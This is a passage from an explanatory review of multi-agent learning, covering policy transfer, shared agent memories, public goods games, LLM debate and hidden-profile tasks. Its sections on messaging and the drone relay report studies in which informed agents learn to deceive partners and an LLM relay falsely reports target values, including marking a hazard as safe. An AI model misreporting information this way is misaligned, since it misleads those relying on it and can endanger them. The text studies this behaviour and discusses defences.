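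The weights correct for differences in behaviour but not for differences between buildings. Suppose the robot at the fork receives records of 100 corridor trips from its adviser, averaging 8.5 points, and gives them the same weight as its own trips, which average −5. The detour starts to look better only after the robot has made 50 trips of its own, when the combined average is (100 × 8.5 − 50 × 5) / 150 = 4. By then the robot has earned about 450 points less than it would have by taking the detour. The records do more harm than the advice did because they put the other building's rewards directly into the robot's estimates.

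The method requires agents with the same possible observations and actions. Their rewards may differ, as long as what improves one agent's behaviour also tends to improve the others'. That condition would not hold for a heavy robot that earns points by pushing doors open and a light robot that damages itself when it tries to.

### Distilling one policy into another

*Distillation* trains a learner to imitate another agent's action probabilities. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

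KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where p is the adviser's probability for each action and q is the learner's. It is 0 when they match. If the adviser takes the corridor 90% of the time and the learner 30%, it is 0.79, and training reduces it by moving the learner towards 90%. The formula contains no reward, so the adviser's policy prevails however often the corridor is blocked. The learner can discover the mistake only if it goes on learning from its own trips afterwards.

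*Policy Distillation and Value Matching in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how a team of agents can merge their policies. Training produces one new policy that is as close as possible to all the agents' policies, and every agent then replaces its own with the new one. Each agent influences the new policy only in situations it has visited.

Suppose two agents have both seen the same situation, and one takes the corridor 90% of the time and the other 30%. The merged policy takes it 60% of the time if divergence is measured from the agents' policies to the merged one, and 66% if it is measured in the other direction. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) reports that subtle differences between versions of policy distillation can drastically change both performance and what the training optimises.

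The 60% and 66% figures hold whichever agent is right about the corridor. Merging policies can also destroy a good division of labour. Suppose one of the two vehicles joining the motorway has learned to take the front gap and the other the rear gap. If neither can tell from its observations which vehicle it is, the merged policy chooses each gap half the time, and the two vehicles, which never clashed before, now clash half the time.

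Agents can avoid this by keeping separate networks. In *Transfer Heterogeneous Knowledge Among Peer-to-Peer Teammates* (2020), teammates periodically share their value predictions, and each agent uses the combined predictions to improve its own network. *Periodic Intra-Ensemble Knowledge Distillation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that distillation worked better than either copying the best agent's network or spending the same effort on extra training with shared experience.

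### Transfer between unlike agents

The corridor advice is an example of *negative transfer*, which *Causal Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) defines as knowledge from one task harming performance on another. One remedy it describes is MAPTF, in which each agent learns whose policy is useful to it and when to stop using that policy. This leaves the decision to the receiver, which can see the results. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem for teams without a fixed expert, where a mediocre adviser may limit a learner's long-term performance. It studies how agents should choose a source of advice and filter what they receive.

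*ASALT* (2026) tested negative transfer by moving skills between StarCraft battles that differed in size and layout. Its method translates situations in one battle into a form that matches those in the other. The study measured how many steps the agents needed to reach 80% of their eventual reward, and their final win rate. The method showed less negative transfer than the alternatives on both measures, but did not eliminate it.

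One test transferred skills from a battle with three marines a side to one with eight. Agents that received both the policy and the critic network learned faster at first and more steadily, but agents that received only the policy finished slightly ahead. This is probably because the critic's estimate of how a three-marine battle is going helps at the start but becomes misleading once eight marines have to coordinate in new ways.

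Few studies of transfer measure conflicting beliefs directly, and the experiments on sharing plans had the same gap. Researchers can tell from scores alone that a transfer did harm, but not why. The learner's score may fall by the same amount whether the adviser has seen different evidence, has different sensors or controls, or plays a different role in the team.

### Shared memories among language models

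Agents built on language models often pass on experience as text. One agent stores a lesson or a record of a task, and another retrieves it when it faces something similar. Reading the entry changes the second agent's behaviour without changing its underlying model. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of such agents in industry, gives the example of RTLFixer, a code-repair system with a shared database of compiler errors and expert repair instructions.

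The survey also reports that these agents tend to repeat past experiences that resemble the current task. A single entry can therefore help or mislead many agents, depending on its quality. *CoMIC* (2026), which proposes sharing memories between cloud servers and devices with little storage, likewise cites evidence that the quality of stored experience affects what agents do later.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested ShareMem, a system in which agents that serve different people learn from one another. ShareMem condenses the agents' experience into general guidance, which each agent applies using only the preferences of the person it serves. An agent booking a flight, for example, could use another agent's discovery that a website rejects certain dates, but it should ignore the other customer's preference for aisle seats. Sharing helped most when an agent had no relevant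 experience of its own. Larger memories and access to more people's preferences did not necessarily improve results.

*MemCo* (2026) applies a similar division to agents that work in different environments. Each agent shares experience that others can reuse but bases its decisions on what it knows about its own surroundings, because a lesson's usefulness depends on the receiver's environment and the decision it faces.

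For the corridor robots, this suggests storing where a lesson came from and how much evidence supports it. "Take the corridor" could mislead any robot that reads it, while "In the east building, the corridor was clear on 243 of 256 trips" lets a robot elsewhere treat the lesson as a first guess. Suppose another robot adds that the corridor in the west building was clear on only 20 of 40 trips. Both entries are correct, but a memory that returned only the entry based on more trips would send robots in the west building to a corridor that is often blocked.

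## When agents cannot be sure they want the same thing

The corridor robots share every payoff, so neither gains by misleading the other. Robots with different owners may share only some of their payoffs, and may not know how much they share. Each robot then has a private belief about whether cooperating is in its interest. These beliefs can conflict, as beliefs about a corridor can, but they are harder to exchange because a robot may gain by making its partner too optimistic about cooperating.

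### A game in which cooperation may not pay

Economists study this problem with the *public goods game*. Each agent has some coins and either contributes them all to a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all the agents, including those that contributed nothing. In the usual version, f lies between 1 and the number of agents, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses an *extended* version in which f can also be lower or higher.

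With two agents and 4 coins each, an agent gets 2f for every agent that contributes, plus 4 if it keeps its own coins:

| Factor | Both contribute | Only one contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 14 each | 7 for the contributor, 11 for the other | 4 each |
| 1.5 | 6 each | 3 for the contributor, 7 for the other | 4 each |
| 0.5 | 2 each | 1 for the contributor, 5 for the other | 4 each |

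At a factor of 3.5, each agent does best by contributing. It gets 14 coins instead of 11 if its partner contributes, and 7 instead of 4 if its partner does not. At 1.5, contributing benefits only the group. Each agent gets 1 more coin by keeping its own, whatever its partner does, but if both keep their coins they end up with 4 each instead of the 6 they would get if both contributed. At 0.5, every contributed coin loses half its value, so both agents should keep their coins.

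Each agent gets its own reading of the factor f, which is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 (readings below 0 count as 0). When f is 3.5, one agent may read 4.1 and contribute while the other reads 1.2 and keeps its coins. They could average their readings if both reported them honestly. But each gains 2f if the other contributes, however low f is, so each has a reason to claim that f is high.

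### How uncertainty reduces cooperation

Orzan and colleagues trained a pool of ten agents with deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate Q-values. They repeatedly picked two agents and a factor between 0.5 and 3.5, and had the pair play 200 rounds. These are the shares of decisions in which the agents contributed at the end of training, averaged over 20 runs:

| Factor | Exact factor | Noisy readings | Noisy readings, with reputation | Noisy readings, with intrinsic rewards |
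|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% |

At a factor of 3.5, uncertainty cut contributions from 98% to 40%, which reduced the average payoff from 13.8 to 8. Missing information explains only part of the drop in contributions. A self-interested agent that knew the range of factors should contribute whenever its reading is above 2, which happens 77% of the time when the true factor is 3.5. The rest of the drop, from 77% to 40%, came from agents that learned to be too cautious.

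The fall from 78% to 16% at a factor of 1.5 is harder to interpret, because self-interested agents should not have contributed in the first place. Simpler agents that stored Q-values in a table kept their coins at this factor even without noise. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the networks contributed because their learning method is not guaranteed to find the self-interested solution, or because they had trained on more games in which contributing pays. Uncertainty may therefore have reduced contributions that helped the group but that the agents had little incentive to make.

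In *Voluntary contributions with risky and uncertain marginal returns*, Levati and Morone (2009) found that uncertainty did not reduce people's contributions when even the worst possible return left the group some gain. The agents' range of factors, by contrast, included values below 1, at which the group loses.

### Reputation, steering agents and intrinsic rewards

One remedy is to give each agent a good or bad *reputation* that its partner can see. Agents earn a good reputation by contributing when their partner's is good and keeping their coins when it is bad. When the factor was 3.5, this raised contributions from 40% to 65%. But the rule leaves reputations unchanged when the true factor is below 1, so whoever keeps the records has to know the true factor, which the agents are unsure about.

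Orzan and colleagues also added *steering agents*, which don't learn. They contribute whenever their reading is at least 1 and their partner has a good reputation. With 90% steering agents in the pool, contributions rose to 98% at a factor of 1.5 and 100% at 3.5, but they also reached 45% at 0.5, where contributing is a waste.

*Intrinsic rewards* change what an agent is trying to achieve. The agent gets 10% of its reward from the real game and 90% from an imagined game against itself. Two copies that both contribute get 4f each, instead of the 4 each would get if neither did. Contributing therefore earns more in the imagined game whenever the factor f is above 1, not just when it is above 2.

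Intrinsic rewards raised contributions at every factor, including 0.5. The average payoff over the four factors in the table still rose from about 5 to 6, because much more is at stake when the factor is high. If cooperation usually destroyed value, the same tendency to contribute would cause large losses. Combining intrinsic rewards with reputation and many steering agents reduced wasteful contributions. With half the pool steering, contributions at a factor of 0.5 were 15%, compared with 34% without intrinsic rewards.

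### Messages that help and messages that deceive

None of these remedies gives the agents more information about the factor. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in public goods games*, tested whether agents could learn to share such information through messages. They report that communication increased cooperation when all the agents were equally uncertain, but that when only some knew the factor, the informed agents learned to deceive and exploit the rest.

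The following details come from the workshop paper behind the article, *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2023). Each agent had one network that chose a message based on its reading, and another that chose an action based on the reading and the messages. The messages were symbols from a fixed set and had no meaning at first. The agents learned separately through REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more likely when they lead to higher rewards than usual. Extra training terms encouraged them to send messages that depended on their readings and to let incoming messages affect their actions.

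In the test with two equally uncertain agents, the readings had a standard error of only 0.5. Some agents also had a statistical model that converted a reading into probabilities for the possible factors. Among these agents, messages raised contributions from 16% to 65% at a factor of 1.5 and from 76% to 92% at a factor of 2.5. Across all four factors tested, their average payoff rose from about 7.7 to 8.1.

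Better knowledge of the factor cannot explain the increase at 1.5, because even agents that knew the factor exactly contributed 2% of the time without messages and 32% with them. The messages may have helped the agents coordinate in some other way, but Orzan and colleagues leave the cause to future work. They note that each agent's messages matched its later actions, and they take this as a sign of reliability. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) cautions that agents can score well on this measure even if their messages are not useful.

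More cooperation was not always better. Among three equally uncertain agents that had the statistical model, messages raised contributions from 1% to 73% at a factor of 0.5 but lowered them from 97% to 82% at a factor of 5.5. The agents contributed more overall but distinguished less between good and bad opportunities. Their average payoff across the six factors tested would have been about 10.4 coins with or without messages.

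In the unequal test, one agent knew the factor and could send messages to a partner whose readings had a standard error of 2:

| Factor | Informed agent, no messages | Informed agent, with messages | Uncertain agent, no messages | Uncertain agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 17% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 17% | 36% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 89% | 61% | 97% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 90% | 80% | 97% |

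With messages, the uncertain agent ended up contributing almost always, whatever the factor. Orzan and colleagues say that messages helped it recover the best strategy at 2.5 and 3.5, but it also contributed almost always at 0.5, where its average payoff fell from about 3.5 to 1.2 while the informed agent's rose from 4.2 to 4.7. The payoffs implied by the table are lower for the uncertain agent with messages at all four factors, even the high ones, because its partner contributes less there.

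An agent in this position would do better without the channel. It may have kept listening partly because its training encouraged it to react to messages. The noise was also four times as large as in the test with equal uncertainty, so the two tests differ in more than what each agent knew.

The statistical model gave some protection when there were two agents. At a factor of 0.5, receivers with the model contributed 47% of the time, compared with 95% for those without it. With one informed agent and two uncertain ones, however, the model made things worse. At the same factor, receivers with the model contributed 77% of the time, compared with 54% for those without it.

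### People exaggerate less than they could

Similar experiments with people had more encouraging results. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard (2018) put students in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, every student had one token to contribute or keep. A contributed token returned either 1.1 tokens to each member or nothing, with equal probability. Each student got a private "High" or "Low" signal that was right 80% of the time, and then sent the others a free message saying "High" or "Low".

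In theory, the messages should reveal nothing about the signals. If they did, and people acted on them, a student with a Low signal could make the others more likely to contribute by saying "High", and would lose nothing by it. Every self-interested student would therefore say "High", whatever their signal.

In practice, students told the truth 98% of the time after a High signal and 89% of the time after a Low one. More than three quarters were truthful in all ten rounds. Most decisions matched the majority among the student's own signal and the two messages. Students with a wrong signal made better decisions when they could communicate.

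Honesty depended on what a lie was worth. If the others are truthful and follow the majority, a false "High" matters only when their signals are split. For a student with a Low signal, it then brings two extra contributions, which are worth something only if the return is in fact high. The expected gain is

0.2 × 0.32 × 2 × 1.1 = 0.14 tokens,

where 0.2 is the chance that the Low signal is wrong and 0.32 is the chance that the others' signals are split. Cox and Stoddard raised this gain to 0.28 by making the signals only 70% accurate and, in another test, to 0.26 by changing the possible returns to 0.3 and 0.8. In both cases, students with a Low signal lied significantly more often and communication helped less.

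People also remained mostly honest in larger groups. *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods* (Cox, de Geest and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 3, 7 and 21 with signals that were 70% accurate. After a Low signal, people told the truth 79%, 75% and 75% of the time. Communication became more useful as groups grew because there were more signals to combine. When the return was high but a person's own signal was Low, messages raised contributions from 18% to 51% in groups of 3 and from 23% to 68% in groups of 21.

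These results don't justify expecting the same honesty from machines. Cox and Stoddard cite evidence that some people dislike lying even when they would gain from it. Training a network only on reward produces no counterpart to that dislike unless its designers add one.

### A relay that misreports to its teammate

Language models might behave more like people because they are trained on human writing. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated drones exploring a grid. A coordinator sent the first drone a list of target cells and their true values, from −1 for a hazard to 2 for the best resource. The first drone had to pass the list to the second, which had no other source of information and chose its cell before the first did. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score and, as a secondary goal, their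 own.

Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the relay's 128 reported values were false, with rates from 37.5% to 75% per run. The relay most often changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2, which could lead the second drone to leave the best cell for the relay.

In the last round of one run, the relay reported the best cell, worth 2, as a hazard and a cell worth 1 as the best. The second drone took the cell worth 1 and the relay took the one worth 2. Their total of 3 was the highest possible, so the false reports didn't lower the team's score and only changed which drone got more. But the relay also reported a real hazard as worth 1. Any later plan based on that report could send a drone into the hazard, and no one could detect that danger from the team's perfect score.

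Huang and colleagues interpret the pattern as strategic deception. However, the experiment did not test a relay without a personal score, so it is unclear how many of the false values were copying mistakes. Mistakes and lies affect the second drone in the same way, but the distinction matters for the remedy. A program can learn to correct a steady bias in honest reports, while a strategic sender can change its lies once the correction is in place.

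### Making reports harder to fake

The receiver is safest when it can check the evidence. If the coordinator attached a digital signature to its list, the relay could withhold the list but not change it. Withholding also becomes harder to hide, because an agent that can prove a high reading has good reason to show it, and its partner can therefore treat silence as a sign of a low one. That inference holds only if the partner knows that the agent has a reading. A signature also does not show that the sensor was right.

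In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) study an expert who wants the best for everyone but cannot prove what it knows about a shared danger. Listeners may still suspect that the expert is exaggerating to make them do more. Colo and Pommey argue that strategic problems like this may help explain why scientific reports have not made people take future risks seriously enough.

When agents cannot check a report immediately, they can compare it with what happens later. In the experiment with 80%-accurate signals, an honest "High" is wrong one time in five, while a "High" from someone who always says it is wrong half the time. A group that stopped trusting anyone with at least five wrong reports out of ten would catch 62% of those who always say "High" and wrongly distrust about 3% of honest senders. Cox and Stoddard's students reacted to weaker evidence, becoming less likely to contribute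 after someone in their group had said "High" and then kept the token, although the sender might have been honest but selfish.

A penalty can make lying unprofitable even if nobody can prove a particular lie. Suppose students pay a fine whenever they say "High" and the return turns out to be zero. A student with a Low signal who lies pays it 80% of the time, so a fine above 0.14 / 0.8, or about 0.18 tokens, outweighs the expected gain of 0.14. At that fine, an honest student with a High signal pays 20% of the time, which costs less than 0.04 tokens on average. If signals are only 70% accurate, the fine has to be about 0.4 tokens and costs these honest students an average of 0.12. Honest agents thus lose more to enforcement when the evidence is less reliable, as did the vehicles that refused to bargain when their reported models differed too much.

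Instructions are less effective without enforcement. Huang and colleagues found that warning agents against exploitative behaviour was often not enough when they still benefited from it, and they mention auditing and rules that reward honest reporting as stronger constraints. Cox and Stoddard describe a similar result that Bochet and Putterman found with people. Neither numerical messages nor promises increased contributions by themselves, but combining them with punishment did.

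Finally, receivers can limit how far a message changes their beliefs. If senders were always honest, a "High" message based on an 80%-accurate signal would multiply the odds of a high return by 4. At the truth rates that Cox and Stoddard observed, it should multiply them by only about 2.8. A student with a Low signal who hears "High" from both others should therefore put the chance of a high return at 67%, instead of the 80% that would be right if senders were always honest. If senders with a Low signal told the truth only half the time, the chance would be 35%, and the two messages would no longer outweigh the student's own signal. "Low" messages need much less discounting, since nobody gains by sending a false one.

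A receiver that knows nothing about a sender's honesty could set a fixed limit, such as letting no message more than double the odds. The limit would also weaken honest warnings. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 10% chance that a corridor is blocked, and a stranger reports rubble there. An honest report of rubble is 50 times as likely if the corridor is blocked as if it is clear, so if the report is honest, the robot should raise its estimate to 85%. With the limit, it stops at 18%, just below the 20% at which a detour becomes the better route, and drives into the corridor.

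## What teams of language models do with divided information

Teams of language models usually communicate in ordinary prose. Nobody gives them a common prior or a sensor model, and they have to decide what to share. The benefit of talking depends on what is divided between them. They may have the same information but give different answers, each may have facts that the others lack, or each may do one part of a job whose parts have to fit together.

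### Same information, different answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so five copies of one model can answer the same question differently. The simplest way to use this variation is to take the most common answer. In *multi-agent debate*, the copies read each other's answers and reasoning and then answer again, for one or more rounds, before the team votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked in *Debate or Vote* how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote.

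In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. An agent with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one is therefore right 60% of the time. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. (Formally, the weights describe a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is Bayes' rule for that distribution.)

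Suppose five agents all start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one. If four of them answer correctly, the weights become 10 and 5, and everyone's belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 67%. If only two answer correctly, the weights become 8 and 7, and their belief falls to 53%. On average three are right, which gives weights of 9 and 6, or 60% again.

The same holds for any numbers. If the total weight is S and the belief in the right answer is p, the weight on that answer is pS. A round with n agents adds np to it on average and n to the total, so

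expected new belief = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A single debate may move the team towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average. The Bayesian agents that exchanged opinions did better because each opinion gave the listener information it had not seen, whereas an answer here is only another random draw from a belief that the listener already shares.

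The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, which is true of identical copies that all hear one another. It also makes the larger simplification that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them.

Voting helps in this model. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. One round of debate before the vote lowers this to 67.5%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but they have all read the same answers, so an unlucky first round makes all of them more likely to be wrong.

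Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote among enough agents will almost certainly pick the right answer if each agent is more likely to give that answer than any other, even if it does so less than half the time. With four options and a 10-percentage-point lead for the right answer, their main guarantee applies only to teams of more than 400 agents. If the most likely answer is wrong, adding voters makes the team more likely to choose it.

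These are the average scores of five-agent teams on seven sets of questions:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Most of Qwen's loss from debating came from arithmetic. Voting alone got 99% of those questions right, but debate got 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. On the other six sets, voting and two rounds of debate both averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting still beat debate by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, so the debating team did worse than one agent alone. This suggests that debate sometimes spreads errors, which the model doesn't predict because its gains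 and losses balance.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 94.3% on school mathematics by voting and at most 94.0% by debating. When Choi and colleagues told copies of the 7B model to play different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate did slightly better than voting on medical questions, scoring 84.2% after two rounds against 82.4%.

### Making right answers count for more

Debate improves the average belief only if right answers influence the agents more than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which an agent that gave the right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, the Qwen2.5-7B team averaged 83% correct, compared with about 71% without this rule. The result shows how much debate could improve, but applying the rule requires already knowing the answers. When the researchers used the majority's answer as a guide instead, the team reached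 76%, just below voting without debate.

Confidence is a more practical signal. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent states its confidence, and more confident answers carry more weight. In the example with weights of 6 and 4, if a right answer adds 1.5 and a wrong one adds 0.5, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 67% in one round. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that the two amounts are reversed, it falls to 52%. Zhu and colleagues prove that debate improves the average belief if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

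Language models often sound confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to use the others' ratings. The training rewarded right answers and penalised confident mistakes. In another version, they sampled ten answers and started the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The table gives results for MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the researchers did not use in training:

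| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen-2.5-7B, GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 76.4% | 33.5% | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 72.7% | 33.9% | 68.0% | 31.6% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 76.9% | 35.0% | 72.0% | 35.2% |
| Trained confidence and varied answers | 76.9% | 36.1% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

On MMLU, the agents did worse than voting before training and at most one point better after it. The gains on GPQA were larger, but confidence may not have been the main reason. Agents that started from varied answers and were trained to pick the best one, with no reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.3% with Qwen and 35.0% with Llama.

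When starting answers were varied, at least one agent began with the right answer in 91% of Qwen debates, up from 79%, and in 90% of Llama debates, up from 74%. Varying the answers also gives rare wrong answers more prominence than they would have had by chance. In ordinary debates, the number of different starting answers barely correlated with how much debate helped (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

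### Learning to judge an argument

Agents can also read one another's reasoning and look for mistakes. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, this appears as a *private critique*, a fixed amount of extra weight that an agent distributes among the answers after reading the discussion. If the critique has a total weight of m and puts b on the right answer on average, the belief in that answer changes by

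(b − mp) / (new total weight).

Suppose the agent starts with weights of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, a belief of 60%. It then adds the five answers and a critique worth 5, of which 4 goes to the right answer on average. A critique split according to the agent's existing belief would have given the right answer only 3, so the advantage is 1. The total weight is now 20, so the expected belief rises by 1/20, to 65%. If the advantage stays at 1, the next two rounds add only 1/30 and 1/40, because the total weight keeps growing.

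Meanwhile, the vote becomes less useful as the agents read the same discussion and start making the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues derive a bound in which N agents whose answers have correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as only about 1.7. Together, the shrinking gains and the growing correlation could explain why teams often do best after a few rounds and then get worse.

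To improve the critique, Liu and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem. In the better of two versions, they showed it one solution with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and rewarded it for then reaching the right answer. These are the average scores of five-agent teams on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Ordinary training: vote, then after debate | Debate training: vote, then after debate |
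|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8%, 33.6% | 34.1%, 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8%, 52.9% | 54.2%, 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2%, 53.6% | 56.7%, 61.6% |

The training made the models better at solving problems alone and at using one another's solutions. However, the agents that debated wrote two answers each, while those that only voted wrote one. With more answers to vote on (32 per problem on three of the sets and 4 on the other), the debate-trained 8B model reached 65.0% without debate. Some of the computing time spent on debate might therefore be just as useful if spent on generating more answers to vote on.

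### Debating only when unsure

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the martingale result with a more optimistic 2025 theory by Hu and co-authors. In that theory, debate can beat voting if at least one agent gives a response that clearly fits the right idea better than any other, because the rest can learn from it. The two results are compatible because Choi and colleagues assume agents that only count answers, while Hu and co-authors assume agents that can recognise that one answer fits better.

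Yoa and colleagues conclude that a team should debate only when debate is likely to help. In their method, a lead agent answers first and stops if it seems sure, judging by the probabilities it gave to the words and symbols in its answer. Otherwise it consults one colleague at a time, starting with one that looks for faults in the answer. On 500 mathematics problems, Gemini-2.0-Flash got 87.2% right with this method, using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote among seven answers got 86.4% right with 5,200 tokens, and a debate among three agents got 74.8% with 11,800.

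With GPT-4.1-mini, the new method scored 74.2%, while voting and debate both scored 73.8%, so the saving in computing is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. The method works because these models were wrong more often when they were uncertain. Answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least certain part had a probability of at least 99%, compared with 50.9% when that probability was below 50%. But missing facts can easily make a lead agent confidently wrong, in which case it never asks for help.

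### When each agent has different facts

Suppose three agents have to choose the cheaper of two flats. All of them know that flat A's rent is 100 a month lower than flat B's. Each also knows of one extra charge of 40 a month at flat A, and each knows of a different one. Each agent calculates that A is still 60 cheaper, so all three choose A. If they shared what they know, they would see that A costs 20 a month more.

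This is a *hidden profile*, a group task in which the facts everyone holds favour a wrong option, but all the members' facts together favour the right one. A vote makes things worse here because all three agents calculate from incomplete facts and choose the same wrong option. Telling each other only their choices would not help either, because they agree from the start.

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced hidden profiles in 1985 to study how people share information. Later experiments, which Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Consilience*, found that people are more likely to mention and repeat facts that several group members already know, so discussion often strengthens their first impression. A 2012 review of 25 years of research found that groups were much less likely to reach the right answer when the facts were divided than when everyone had all of them.

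In 2025, Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench to test language models in the same way. It has 65 tasks, some from earlier studies with people. Every agent gets the shared facts and a private clue, and the team discusses the problem before deciding. In tests of 15 models from four families, neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicted whether its team would succeed.

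Babu and colleagues report HiddenBench scores for 12 models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4 from 2026. These are some of them:

| Model | Divided facts, no discussion | Divided facts, discussion in fixed turns | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 15% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 28% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 35% | 61% |
| Mistral-24B | 7% | 47% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 38% | 91% |
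| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 43% | 95% |
| Average of all 12 models | 9% | 27% | 70% |

Scores before discussion were so low because the shared facts point to the wrong answer. Discussion helped every model, but usually recovered less than half of the drop in score caused by dividing the facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve nearly all the tasks when it had all the facts, so its failures came mainly from how its agents shared and used them. The smallest models also had trouble with the reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 27% of the tasks even when it had all the facts.

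### Asking for what nobody has mentioned

Babu and colleagues' method, Consilience, adds a program that guides the discussion without answering the question itself. It repeats four steps:

1. Every agent reports a probability for each option, based on its own facts and the discussion so far.
2. The program measures how unsure the group is and how much the agents disagree. It also checks whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points, and whether the group has become confident too soon.
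3. It picks a request. It can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, give a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned, or contribute after saying little.
4. It picks the speaker. Challenges and explanations go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and requests for facts go to the one that has spoken least.

If the three agents choosing a flat had all announced that A was cheaper, the program would detect high confidence based on little new evidence. It could then prompt them for facts that nobody had mentioned. With the first charge included, A would still be cheaper by 60. The second would reduce the difference to 20, and the third would make B cheaper.

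Consilience averaged 83% over the 12 models when it used fixed rules to choose requests, compared with 27% for discussion in fixed turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right, and Llama-3.1-8B got 80%. Using a language model or a small trained network to choose requests gave slightly lower averages, between 77% and 80%.

Babu and colleagues may have left out 20 tasks when they tested their own method, Consilience, because its scores are all consistent with 45 tasks while those for the other methods fit 65. Even if the agents using fixed turns had failed all 20 of those tasks, their average on the other 45 would be only about 39%, so Consilience's improvement over fixed turns is too large for the missing tasks to explain. Its 83% to 70% lead over giving every agent all the facts is much less secure, because 20 unusually hard tasks could account for that gap.

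In a second test, based on planning group trips, agents with divided facts that talked in fixed turns, without Consilience, got 50% right on average across the models. Agents that had all the facts but did not talk got 37%. Consilience reached 67% with its best controller. Discussion may do better than full information because it also gives the models more steps in which to work through the facts.

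Consilience also has a statistical guarantee, which is easy to misread. Before sending each message, the program tries out every possible request and measures how much each would improve a score that combines agreement, new evidence, repetition and length. The *regret* of a request is how much less it improves the score than the best request does. The program uses practice discussions to set a limit on regret that its first choice should meet with, for example, 90% probability. It replaces any choice that exceeds the limit.

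This guarantee applies to the score, not to whether the team's answer is right. A controller that often chose badly in practice would also get a looser limit, which would make the guarantee easy to meet. Since the program has already tried all the requests, it could use the best one every time, and no limit would be needed.

The exact choice of request may not matter much, since teams still did well when Babu and colleagues picked at random from the requests within the limit. Accuracy fell most when they removed the request that brings in agents that have said little, and it also fell substantially without the request for new facts. A program that asked each agent in turn for a fact nobody had mentioned might therefore achieve much of the benefit with much less compute, although they did not test one.

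### Two halves of a maze

Even agents that share their facts may misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), two agents have to cross a 6 × 6 maze, and each can see only about half the squares. They must agree on every move, as in the maze where other agents exchanged probabilities, but here nobody tells them what form their messages should take. They score 1 if they reach the goal; otherwise, their score depends on how much closer they got.

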